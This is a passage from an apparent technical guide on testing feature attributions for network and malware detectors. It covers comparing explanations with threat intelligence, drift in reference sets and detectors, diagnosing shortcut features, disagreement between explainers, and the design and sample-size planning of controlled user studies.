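Qian and colleagues made a similar comparison using ATT&CK techniques. Their system, Malaika, uses language-model agents to read an app's code and report its malicious behaviour. It does not explain a detector's score, so the results concern claims about the malware, not attributions. They tested 20 Android apps, and the reference for each was a list of the techniques that public sources document for its family. This reference still has the same weaknesses. The table shows results for Malaika and two general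 coding agents, averaged over three runs.

| System and model | Precision | Recall | Techniques in the reference | Techniques not in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.6% | 24.6% | 75 | 37 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 59.0% | 51.3% | 159 | 110 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 56.2% | 18.8% | 56 | 41 |

Malaika was the most precise and Claude Code found the most techniques. But a family's list combines techniques from many variants and reports, and a single app may use only some of them. Malaika's recall of 24.6% may therefore understate the share of the apps' actual techniques that it found.

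Precision can be misleading too, as Qian and colleagues found when they checked one app from the GolfSpy family by hand. Claude Code, with an added malware-analysis guide, reported eight techniques that were in the reference and nine that were not. Three of those nine were real behaviours that the family's list omitted or filed under another technique. Malaika also had eight matches, and one of its three mismatches was a real behaviour. Counting the real behaviours as correct would raise Claude Code's precision from 47% to 65% and Malaika's from 73% to 82%. The remaining mismatches included errors, such as an ATT&CK identifier that doesn't exist. An analyst should check a sample of mismatches by hand before a tester reports them all as mistakes.

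### Gaps, delays and errors in the intelligence

A gap in the intelligence lowers precision, because the attribution is penalised for including a feature that was part of the attack. A false entry lowers recall, because the attribution is penalised for leaving out something that never happened.

Threat intelligence sources commonly have gaps. Emeksiz and colleagues found that research by security firms and one other type of source together covered 92.6% of the attacks in their study. But they included an attack only if at least one public source had a related signal on or before the day it happened, so the real coverage must be lower. They also cite earlier research that found only 2.5% to 4.0% overlap between different vendors' indicators. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that collects indicators from social media. Six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of what it found, although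 some of those indicators may have been false alarms. Because sources overlap so little, a feature's absence from one source's reports is weak evidence that attackers do not rely on it.

Delay matters most for new attacks. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the addresses and domain names that 16 providers published for six critical vulnerabilities. The first ones appeared between 2 and 30 days after disclosure. The longest delay was for a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program that criminals exploited widely in 2023. After 30 days, the providers published 44% of the eventual 149 addresses. They reached 98% five days later and took another 24 days to add the rest. Even a good explanation of a MOVEit alert from the first month would have had no addresses to match.

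The tester chooses a report by the name of the malware family, so a wrong name can lead to the wrong report. Researchers often take family names from VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. In four of the five datasets that Fan and colleagues used, an app belonged to a family if more than half of the engines agreed on the name. *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that when several engines make the same mistake, tools that combine their labels may spread it instead of correcting it.

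*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports on a year of daily labels from 65 VirusTotal engines for more than 14,000 files. Some groups of engines were so strongly correlated that their labels should not count as independent votes, and some engines easily produced false positives. Requiring a minimum number of engines to agree made the labels more stable, but a badly chosen minimum caused other problems. If a file's family name changes, the reference set for an alert about that file changes too, even though the file and the detector are the same.

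### When the same source supplied the training labels

Suppose a feed wrongly lists all of a hosting company's servers as malicious, and those servers use port 8443. An engineer labels the training data with the feed, and the detector learns that port 8443 is a sign of an attack. A tester then builds the reference set from the same feed, sees port 8443 in both the attribution and the reference, and counts a match, which raises the score because the detector and the reference share the feed's mistake.

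This kind of circularity is hard to avoid in malware research because antivirus engines supply so many of the labels. A second feed may not help if it repeats the first or draws on the same engines. Alharbi and Syed acknowledge that their reference comes from antivirus labels and software, not from watching the malware run. Part of it comes from capa, which infers what a program can do from the contents of its file. The detector also reads the file's contents, so a program that disguises its functions could mislead both.

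The tester should list the sources behind the training labels and build the reference set from different ones. AndroTruth, for example, takes its family labels only from expert reports and uses no antivirus output. Checking where a report's information came from also helps, since two firms may have copied the same original. If the tester can't find an independent source, the score can still show whether an explanation is consistent with the feed, but it is not outside evidence that the detector's reasons are sound.

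### The January and June sets

The reference set from the January report contains the new domain, the regular interval and port 8443. The attribution's top four features for the invented alert are those three and the source subnet. Precision is 3 out of 4, recall is 3 out of 3 and F1 is 0.86.

In June, the same firm reports that the attackers have changed their methods. They now use older domains and port 443, encrypt their traffic with self-signed certificates and run their code inside a legitimate signed program. The new reference set contains the regular interval, the self-signed certificate and the parent process. The tester scores the same attribution again.

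| Reference set | Matches in the top four | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: new domain, interval, port 8443 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| June: interval, certificate, parent process | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The score has fallen by two thirds, to below the average for random picks (0.43), but the model and the attribution are unchanged, so the fall is not evidence that the explanation has become less faithful. The new domain still added 0.25 to the model's score for that connection, regardless of what attackers did five months later.

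The fall does suggest that the detector may now be looking for the wrong things, which the tester can check by scoring a connection with only the June behaviours. It would start from the base score of 0.10, gain 0.20 for the interval and 0.05 for the certificate, and lose 0.05 for the signed parent process. The total of 0.30 is well below the alert threshold of 0.50, so the detector would miss the attack. The detector also counts the signed parent process as evidence that a connection is harmless, although it is now part of the attackers' method.

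But the June report may describe only some of the attackers. If others still use the January methods, the January set remains valid for their attacks, so the tester should keep both sets and match each alert to the right one. With real models, the tester would also have to determine whether a poor match comes from the model or the explainer.

A different cut-off could have hidden the change completely. If the tester had counted the six largest contributions, positive or negative, F1 would have been 0.67 both times, because those six include all three January features and all three June features. The June score would also have included credit for the parent process, although the detector counts it as evidence against an attack.

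### Drift in malware detectors

The invented June report is an example of drift, and studies of real malware suggest that drift can be severe. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a detector made of decision trees. Detection F1 combines precision and recall for finding malware and does not measure the quality of explanations.

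| Test period | Detection F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (months held out from training) | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As the detector aged, it missed more malware but did not raise more false alarms. A missed attack produces no alert and no attribution, so by the last period, an alignment score averaged over correctly classified attacks would cover only about a third of attacks. These would probably be the ones most like the old training data, so the explanations could keep matching the old intelligence while the detector failed on most new malware. A tester who monitors alignment should publish the share of missed attacks alongside the alignment score.

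The speed of drift varies a lot. On an older Android dataset, Haque and colleagues found a milder decline in LightGBM's detection F1, from 86.0% to 68.2%. Alharbi and Syed cite a study in which an Android detector fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They also note that detectors trained on EMBER2024, a recent collection of Windows files, withstood several weeks of drift. So a few weeks of testing may reveal no problem, but that doesn't mean a reference set can go unchecked for a year.

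Malware developers cause some drift deliberately. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and change their code until nothing detects it. The usual remedy for drift is to have experts label new samples regularly and retrain the detector on them, which is slow and expensive.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes a way to look for drift without using the detector. The method finds features that are clearly associated with malware or harmless software in the training data, then checks whether any of these associations have reversed in later data. In the invented example, a signed parent process might have been associated with harmless connections in January and with malicious ones in June. If an association has reversed, the detector is relying on an outdated cue, and the tester should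 look for newer intelligence about that feature.

### A re-scoring routine

A tester should review the reference set when someone publishes or corrects a report on a relevant threat, when MITRE releases a new version of ATT&CK, or when a file's family label changes. A change to the detector, its features or the explainer's settings should also trigger a review, as should a drift alarm. Alharbi and Syed plan to compare each week's features and scores with those from a fixed earlier period and raise an alarm when they differ too much. If none of these things happens for three months, the tester should review the set anyway, since relevant changes may have gone unnoticed.

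The tester makes each change in a new copy of the reference set and keeps the old one. A second person checks the changed entries, and the tester scores the same stored alerts against both versions. Because nothing else differs, any change in the scores comes from the reference set. If the engineers have also retrained the detector, the tester needs to score both the old and new detectors against both versions, which gives four results. Otherwise an improvement from retraining could hide a decline caused by new intelligence.

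To check earlier explanations against updated threat intelligence, the tester has to store each attribution as the analyst saw it, along with the detector version, the explainer settings and the background data. Running SHAP again six months later with newer background traffic could give different contributions for the same alert.

Past alerts need particular care because new intelligence may describe new attacks or reveal more about old ones. Each intelligence entry should therefore record both when the attackers behaved that way and when someone published it. If a researcher discovers in May that the January attackers had also used self-signed certificates, the hypothetical January alert then has three possible scores.

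| Question | Reference set | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the explanation match what was known in January? | New domain, interval, port 8443 | 0.86 |
| Does it match what is now known about the January attacks? | New domain, interval, port 8443, certificate | 0.75 |
| Does it match the attackers' methods in June? | Interval, certificate, parent process | 0.29 |

The 0.86 is the fair measure of how plausible the explanation could have looked to an analyst at the time. The 0.75 is the better measure of how well it matched the attack itself. The 0.29 is useful only for deciding whether the detector needs attention now. A tester who applied the latest set to every old alert would report 0.29 for all three questions and might wrongly conclude that the January explanation was poor.

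A new attack may have no reference set at first, in which case the tester should mark the alert as not yet scored. In the six cases that Kodituwakku and colleagues tracked, the last known indicators appeared within about eleven weeks of disclosure, so a score calculated after three months would have included all of them. These indicators were addresses and domain names, but detailed reports on how an attack worked may take longer to appear.

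## Finding the cause of a disagreement

For the invented alert, the attribution, the analyst and the threat intelligence differ on three features. The source subnet adds 0.12 to the score, but neither the analyst nor any report mentions it. Port 8443 adds 0.15, although only the January report supports it. The self-signed certificate adds just 0.05, although the analyst and the June report both mention it. The cause could be the explainer, the model, the analyst or the reference set, and a low agreement score isn't enough to identify which. Five tests can distinguish most of these causes.

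### An order for the tests

The tester starts by changing the feature and watching the score, because this takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The new value should come from the explainer's background data, so that the test and the attribution make the same comparison. If the fall in the score matches the attribution, the explainer is right about that feature, and the disagreement is between the model and the experts. The vendor's case-notes explainer fails this test on the certificate, so there is no point in asking analysts about its output.

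A second explainer helps when changing one feature can't identify the cause of the disagreement, for instance because several features act in combination. It should use the same background data as the first. If the two explainers still differ, the tester changes features again, this time in groups.

Next, a second analyst marks the alert without seeing the attribution, the verdict or the first analyst's marks. The first analyst named the bytes sent, which add only 0.03 and appear in neither the January nor the June reference set. If the second analyst leaves them out, the first analyst's mark was probably a personal habit and not a reason to change the detector. The tester also looks for newer intelligence, since the reports may have missed a feature or gone out of date.

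Retraining without the feature comes last because it takes the most work. It shows whether a detector needs the feature to find attacks. It can't show whether the original detector used the feature, but changing the feature already showed that. The comparison between the original and retrained detectors should use data from another office or a later month, because held-out data from the same collection will contain the same shortcut.

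*UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, describes a quick screen that needs no altered inputs. The screen takes examples that contain a suspicious cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. For the subnet, these examples are harmless connections from the suspect office. Suppose the detector flags 40 of 400 such connections (10%) and 80 of 4,000 harmless connections from elsewhere (2%). The gap is far too large to be chance, but people in that office may also use port 8443 more than others do, which could explain it. The result is a good reason to change the subnet and see whether the score changes, and *UNMASK* also uses the screen to prompt such tests.

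### The subnet, the port and the certificate

The table shows what happens when the tester changes each disputed feature of the invented alert, which originally scored 0.82.

| Feature | Attribution | Score after the change | Analyst | January report | June report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source subnet | +0.12 | 0.70 | No | No | No |
| Port 8443 | +0.15 | 0.67 | No | Yes | No |
| Self-signed certificate | +0.05 | 0.77 | Yes | No | Yes |

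All three changes match the attribution, so the explainer is not at fault.

Moving the connection to another subnet lowers the score by 0.12, so the attribution is right. The analyst is also right that an address block is not a sign of an attack, which means the model is using a shortcut. The shortcut can decide whether an alert goes out. A connection with a regular interval and port 8443 scores 0.45, below the threshold of 0.50, but the same connection from the suspect subnet scores 0.57.

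To confirm this, the tester retrains the detector without the subnet. Suppose the original detector finds 95% of attacks in the offices that supplied its training data and 78% in a new office, while the retrained one finds 94% and 90%. Using the subnet then improved detection slightly in the original offices but reduced it in the new one. Before deleting the column, the tester should still check whether the office on that subnet really has more infections, perhaps because its machines run older software. If so, the subnet does indicate risk, but only until somebody updates the machines.

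The model is out of date in relying on port 8443. The January report shows that the port was once a real sign of this malware, but no current source supports it. To a tester with only the June report, this case would look similar to the previous one. The remedy is different, though, because deleting the port would discard evidence about attackers who still use it. Retraining on recent attacks would instead let the model adjust the port's weight.

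The certificate is the reverse case, because the model gives it too little weight even though the analyst's judgement and the June report both indicate that it matters. This helps explain why the detector would miss the June attack, which scores 0.30. The certificate would have to add 0.25 for that attack to reach the threshold.

A small weight may be correct, because printers and test servers often have self-signed certificates too. If 60% of recent attacks have one, a weight of 0.05 is too small if 1% of harmless connections also do, but may be about right if 40% do. Analysts who mostly read about attacks can easily forget the harmless cases, so the tester should count them before concluding that the model is wrong.

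### Why explainers disagree with one another

Two explainers can produce different explanations of the same model even if neither has a bug. One reason is that their baselines differ. Bhusal and colleagues note that users of Occlusion can choose its baseline values, so two people can get different attributions from the same method.

Correlated features can also cause a disagreement. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani cite work by Huang and Marques-Silva showing that SHAP's assumption of independent features can produce misleading attributions. LIME makes the same assumption, so both methods may test the model on combinations of values it has rarely seen. An explainer that keeps correlated features together avoids this.

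Explainers may also disagree because they explain different things. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe SHAP as identifying which features influence the output and by how much, and the logic-based VoTE-XAI as identifying which features and values justify it. Although the two methods often selected different features, VoTE-XAI missed none of SHAP's top-ranked ones.

Kumar and Thing compared SHAP with Trustee, which trains a decision tree to imitate a detector's behaviour on a whole dataset. Because SHAP explains individual cases, they took one path through the tree at a time, ran SHAP on the traffic that followed it, and calculated the share of the path's features that were also among SHAP's top features. The average share was 0.381 for the detector HorusEye and zero for ENIDrift. For a third detector, Kitsune, the published average is 0.167, but the three scores listed for it, 0.4, 0.6 and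 0.1, average 0.37.

Kumar and Thing conclude that SHAP and the decision tree agree for HorusEye and conflict for the other two detectors. But the tree for HorusEye predicted the detector's output less accurately than always guessing its average would have. The tree's partial agreement with SHAP is therefore no evidence about HorusEye. Before using a second explainer to settle a disagreement, a tester should check that it accurately reflects the detector.

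### How practitioners settle such conflicts

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered methods to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not directly comparable.

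The researchers turned these views into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires them to be in the same positions. For the invented alert, the correct attribution and the case-notes explainer both include the new domain and the regular interval in their top four features. Feature agreement is therefore 0.50, the same as for random picks. Rank agreement is zero because the certificate moves both features down a place in one of the lists.

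Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on tables, text and images. They increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, so random variation between runs was not the main cause of the disagreements. One of their models was a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. For that model, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

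Methods that calculate similar quantities agreed closely with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, were one such pair. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value were another. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Two explainers may therefore agree simply because their calculations are similar.

In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

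- **The method seemed better in general (33%).** People mentioned its theory, its stability or how recently it was published.
- **The explanation matched their intuition (32%).**
- **LIME or SHAP suited data in tables (23%).**

None of these reasons involves testing the model. Choosing by intuition is especially risky, because it would favour the case-notes explainer.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, is 12 of these 14 people. These responses show that the problem is real, but the sample is too small to estimate how common each response is.

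Li and Gadyatskaya mention combining several explainers as a possible remedy for malware detection. An average would give analysts one answer, but not necessarily the right one. For example, averaging the correct attribution with the case-notes attribution puts the certificate third, at +0.185, and drops the subnet to fifth, at +0.06. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of a model's training. That may spare users some confusion, but agreement is poor evidence that the explainers are right once engineers have trained the model to produce it.

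### Shortcuts that explanations helped to find

Researchers have used explanations to find real shortcuts in network detectors. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes four intrusion detectors trained on traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Trustee produced trees with identical top levels for all four, which pointed to the time-to-live value. LIME and SHAP also pointed to it, but the paper calls their evidence "necessary but not sufficient" to prove a shortcut.

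The researchers then checked the university's network and found that, because of its flat structure, nearly all the machines producing benign traffic had the same time-to-live value. The detectors could therefore recognise the machines without learning anything about attacks. After collecting new data, the researchers found another apparent shortcut in the trees, the initial window size in the return direction of a connection. They changed the data collection again, and no obvious shortcut remained. Removing one shortcut can expose another, so the tester should repeat the diagnosis after every retraining.

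Kumar and Thing tested a suspected shortcut by changing the traffic. Kitsune learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alert when new traffic differs too much from it. Trustee's tree suggested that Kitsune relied mainly on the number and size of packets. An earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues had taken a recorded attack by Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices, and spread out its packets so that only 10–50, 30–70 or 50–90 arrived per second. Kitsune's anomaly scores fell to the level of harmless traffic, although the attack was still present.

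Kumar and Thing ran the same altered recordings through three other detectors. HorusEye's scores also fell, but by less, HELAD's hardly changed, and the results for ENIDrift were inconclusive. A high packet rate can be a sign of an attack, since some attacks flood a network. But HorusEye's designers had already noted that the attack in this dataset was too fast to represent a real infection, and a detector that relies on that speed would miss a slower attack.

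Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani cite a study by Drichel and colleagues of neural networks that detect domain names generated by botnets. Explanations revealed a bias in the classifiers, and performance fell once the researchers removed it. One would expect this drop if the bias had contributed to the original accuracy.

Network addresses are a common suspected cause of disagreement. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) warns that they can look predictive in a network with fixed addresses but become unreliable when addresses change or several machines share one. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that in a widely used dataset of encrypted traffic with 14 categories, identifiers of individual connections may reveal the category, though this depends heavily on the application. A check that averages over all types of traffic could therefore miss a shortcut that affects only one type.

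### Shortcuts that explanations missed

In all of these cases, people who knew a lot about networks were already looking for something wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people have no particular suspicion. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on a signal if adding the signal switched more than 85% of predictions for other classes to the matching class. In the models they called normal, adding the signal switched fewer than 10%.

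They then explained pictures containing the tag and compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect match. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method.

| Explainer | X-rays: model relies on the tag | X-rays: model ignores it | Dog photos: model relies on the tag | Dog photos: model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
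| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The explainers highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But they also highlighted it when the model didn't use it, and on the dog photos the highlighting hardly differed between the two cases. Someone who saw a highlighted tag would have learned little about whether the model used it. All the explainers did poorly at revealing a model's reliance on background blur.

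The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew about possible false signals. Those who did not know gave a defective model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad explanations and 4 with none. The explanations may have made them more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale and not a rejection.

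Knowing about the signals didn't help people who used SmoothGrad explanations. They still rated the defective model 3, compared with 4 for a sound one. Only people who knew about the signals and had a concept-based explanation rejected the defective model, giving it a median rating of 2. That type of explanation measures how much a model depends on a concept the user chooses, such as the tag, so the user has to suspect the tag already.

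*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explainer on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. But an explanation can contain a clue that a busy reader overlooks, so a good score for the explainer doesn't contradict the results with people.

A more recent experiment supports the concern about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photos of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a watermark. In a second, half of each had one, so the watermark carried no information. A third version had no watermarks. The model trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since its chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% on photos where the watermark was uninformative.

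All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average attribution, whichever data the model was trained on. Whether the test photo had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation. In a comparison of the first two versions, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3%.

The result for models that had never seen a watermark is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it looks, because the models' accuracy fell somewhat when watermarks appeared. The watermark therefore affected their output and deserved some of the attribution. The comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks is better evidence. Clark and colleagues also recoded the photos so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values. Some methods then gave the same area less attribution with a watermark than without one. The baseline is probably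 the cause, since a method that compares every pixel with zero tends to favour high values.

These experiments used images, where a blurred background can go unnoticed. The subnet is easier to spot in a table of traffic features because it has its own named column. But a reader still needs a reason to doubt it. A time-to-live value at the top of a list looks like sound technical evidence to anyone who doesn't know how the university built its network.

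Comparing many attributions may reveal patterns that a single one does not. For example, Høyheim and colleagues grouped network flows and separated out almost all those with a planted value. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a similar method, SpRAy, on images. It had trouble with complex features and with data in which very few examples contradicted the shortcut. In most of their datasets, one group of these contradicting examples had only eight training images and two validation images. Having so few also made it hard to choose settings for the methods that correct a shortcut, although methods based on explanations generally corrected the models better than the others.

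A security team should therefore list suspicious features, such as addresses, connection identifiers, timestamps, time-to-live values and packet rates, before it reads any attributions. Adebayo and colleagues recommend explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with that signal. To test the subnet, the team would explain malicious verdicts on connections from the suspect office. The tester then changes the subnet, because an attribution alone may be a false alarm.

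### A decision table

| Finding | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High attribution, but changing the feature barely moves the score | Explainer | Change linked features together before rejecting it |
| Changing the feature matches its attribution, but no analyst or report supports it | Model uses a shortcut | Retrain without it and test on data from elsewhere |
| Changing the feature matches its attribution, but only old reports support it | Model is out of date | Retrain on recent attacks |
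| Analysts and current reports support the feature, but changing it barely moves the score | Model underuses it | Count how often it occurs in harmless traffic, then retrain |
| One analyst names the feature, but a second, working blind, does not | Analyst | Record the disagreement and don't count the feature as a miss |
| The model and both analysts use the feature, but no report mentions it | Reference set has a gap | Look for newer intelligence |

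The table can give the wrong answer when two features carry the same information. Suppose a detector adds 0.40 to its score if either of two linked fields looks suspicious, and both do. Changing one field leaves the score unchanged, although each field has an exact Shapley value of 0.20. Changing both shows that the detector uses at least one of them. No experiment can find a single correct way to divide the credit, because that depends on how contribution is defined.

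A feature may keep working on new data even though no analyst or report can explain it, like the "author_dot" feature that interested Bhusal and colleagues' malware expert. Such a feature could be a shortcut or a discovery, so the tester should leave the case open until someone has examined more attacks from an independent source.

A wrong explanation is hardest to find when it causes no disagreement. If the detector relies on the subnet but the explainer reports the certificate, the attribution will match the analyst's judgement and the June report, so nobody will look for a problem. To catch this, the tester has to change features, including those with low attributions, in a random sample of alerts where all three match.

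## Running a controlled study of usefulness

To find out whether a faithful and plausible attribution also helps its reader, a tester has to compare people's decisions with and without it. Researchers rarely run this experiment. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 128 papers that tested their claims on people, about 0.7% of the total. In many of those, researchers only asked participants whether they found an output explainable.

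### Task and participants

The task closest to triage is judging whether each alert is a real attack, which requires alerts that somebody has already labelled as real or false. Forward simulation, in which people predict the detector's output, doesn't need these labels because the correct answer is the output itself. A third task is to show people the detector's verdicts and ask which are wrong. For alerts, this is the same as judging whether the attack is real, but the tester can also include connections that the detector did not flag, to see whether explanations help people find missed attacks.

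Forward simulation is cheap to run, but it asks participants to guess the model's score, which analysts can already see on their screens. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with the real task.

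Because analysts' time is scarce, many researchers recruit participants online instead. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) recruited 320 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to interpret explanations of credit-limit decisions. Of these, 81% had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit. People this unfamiliar with the process can read a bar chart of feature scores but can't easily tell whether the reasons given for a decision make sense.

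Non-experts may benefit less from explanations than analysts would. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin, who found that feature contributions improved people's understanding and trust more when they had some expertise in the task. But non-experts could also benefit more, because an explanation may tell a beginner something that an analyst already knows.

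### Comparison arms

A study needs at least three arms: the alert data alone, the data with the detector's score, and the data with both the score and the explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference in results between the last two. A tester who omits the second arm will count the score's effect as part of the explanation's.

The measured benefit of an explanation depends on what it is compared with. Haag's meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), combined experiments from 27 articles. Compared with no AI support, a prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with the prediction alone, the improvement was 0.09. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction. In a well-known study of SHAP in surgery, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen better with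 the system than without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise the study because no arm showed the anaesthetists the prediction alone.

It is also worth including a placebo arm, which shows explanations in the usual format but with useless content, such as randomly chosen features. If people do equally well with the placebo, the real explanation may only have made them slow down and look again. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with a placebo and with no explanation, and found that the actionable explanations raised performance. A survey would have missed this benefit, because participants' own ratings suggested that all three arms were equally good.

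### Who sees what

In a between-person design, each participant works either with or without explanations. This is simple, but one group may happen to get the better analysts. In a within-person design, each participant works both with and without explanations, so each person's results can be compared across the two conditions.

A crossover is a within-person design that also balances the alerts across conditions. Half the participants see set A with explanations and set B without, and the other half see the reverse. If one set is easier, it helps both conditions. The tester should also vary which condition comes first, since people improve with practice.

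The main danger in a crossover study is that knowledge carries over. After twenty explained alerts, an analyst may have learned that the detector relies on the source subnet, and will remember this when the explanations are removed. This makes the explanations look less useful than they are. A between-person design avoids the problem, but a crossover is usually the only practical choice for a small team of analysts.

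### Outcomes

Accuracy can stay the same even when people change how they decide. Suppose two analysts each review 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts. One catches 45 attacks and correctly dismisses 25 harmless alerts, while the other catches 25 attacks and correctly dismisses 45 harmless alerts. Both are right 70% of the time, but the first would escalate far more of a SOC's daily alerts.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person tells attacks from harmless activity, and it is the same for both analysts (a $d'$ of 1.28). The criterion is how much evidence a person requires before calling something an attack, and it is −0.64 for the first analyst and +0.64 for the second. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on recognising themes in text, used sensitivity and criterion as its main outcomes and accuracy as a secondary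 one. An explanation that only shifts the criterion does not make analysts better at recognising attacks, though the shift may still be useful if they were missing too many.

The tester should also record the time per alert and the consequences of each type of mistake. Ratings of confidence and clarity are easy to collect, but several of the studies below show that they are poor substitutes for measuring decisions.

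### Sample size

Suppose people judge 60% of alerts correctly with the score alone, and the tester wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. Power is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and testers usually aim for 80%. With a 5% risk of a false positive, the number of independent judgements in each arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.2275)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}470$$

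Judgements by the same person are not independent, because a good analyst tends to be right on many alerts. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person judges $m$ alerts, the tester has to multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 alerts per person, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 1.95, so each arm needs about 2,870 judgements, or 144 people.

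| Alerts per person | People per arm | Judgements per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 20 | 144 | 2,880 |
| 50 | 102 | 5,100 |
| 100 | 88 | 8,800 |

Giving each person more alerts to judge soon stops reducing the number of people the study needs. Each arm needs at least 74 people, more than most SOCs employ, however many alerts each person judges.

A crossover needs far fewer people because each person works in both conditions, so lasting differences between people cancel out. If each person handles 20 alerts per condition, 70 people would be enough, compared with 288 for the two arms above. A team of 12 analysts would be enough if each handled about 117 alerts per condition. This calculation assumes that explanations help everyone equally. If they help some analysts and hinder others, results from 12 people can't show what would happen in another SOC.

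The number of different alerts matters too. If 70 people all judge the same ten alerts, the study mainly describes those ten. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports a similar limit for studies that compare automatic scores with human ratings. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the researchers had 80% power to detect only correlations of at least 0.50.

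Testers often keep sample sizes manageable by assuming a large effect. *Explanation Navigator* assumed a conventional medium effect, which required 53 people in each of its conditions. If the true effect of an explanation is closer to Haag's average of 0.09 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,940 people in each.

### When the arms look the same

If a study finds no significant difference, the explanations may not help, or the study may have been too small to tell. An equivalence test can distinguish the two. Before collecting data, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. The tester then checks whether the true difference is unlikely to exceed that margin in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive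 margins.

The choice of equivalence margin can change a study's conclusion. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether people care more about getting an explanation when a hiring system makes more mistakes. The estimated change was 0.010, with a 90% interval from −0.011 to 0.030. This counted as equivalent to no change with a margin of 0.05, but not with a margin of 0.03, because the upper end of the interval was 0.0304 before rounding.

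A margin of five percentage points may be acceptable for overall accuracy but too wide for attacks, where it would mean missing one more in every twenty. Narrower margins need larger samples, however. If the true difference is zero and accuracy is 60%, a five-point margin requires about 1,650 independent judgements per arm, and a three-point margin about 4,570.

### Students judging incomes and school results

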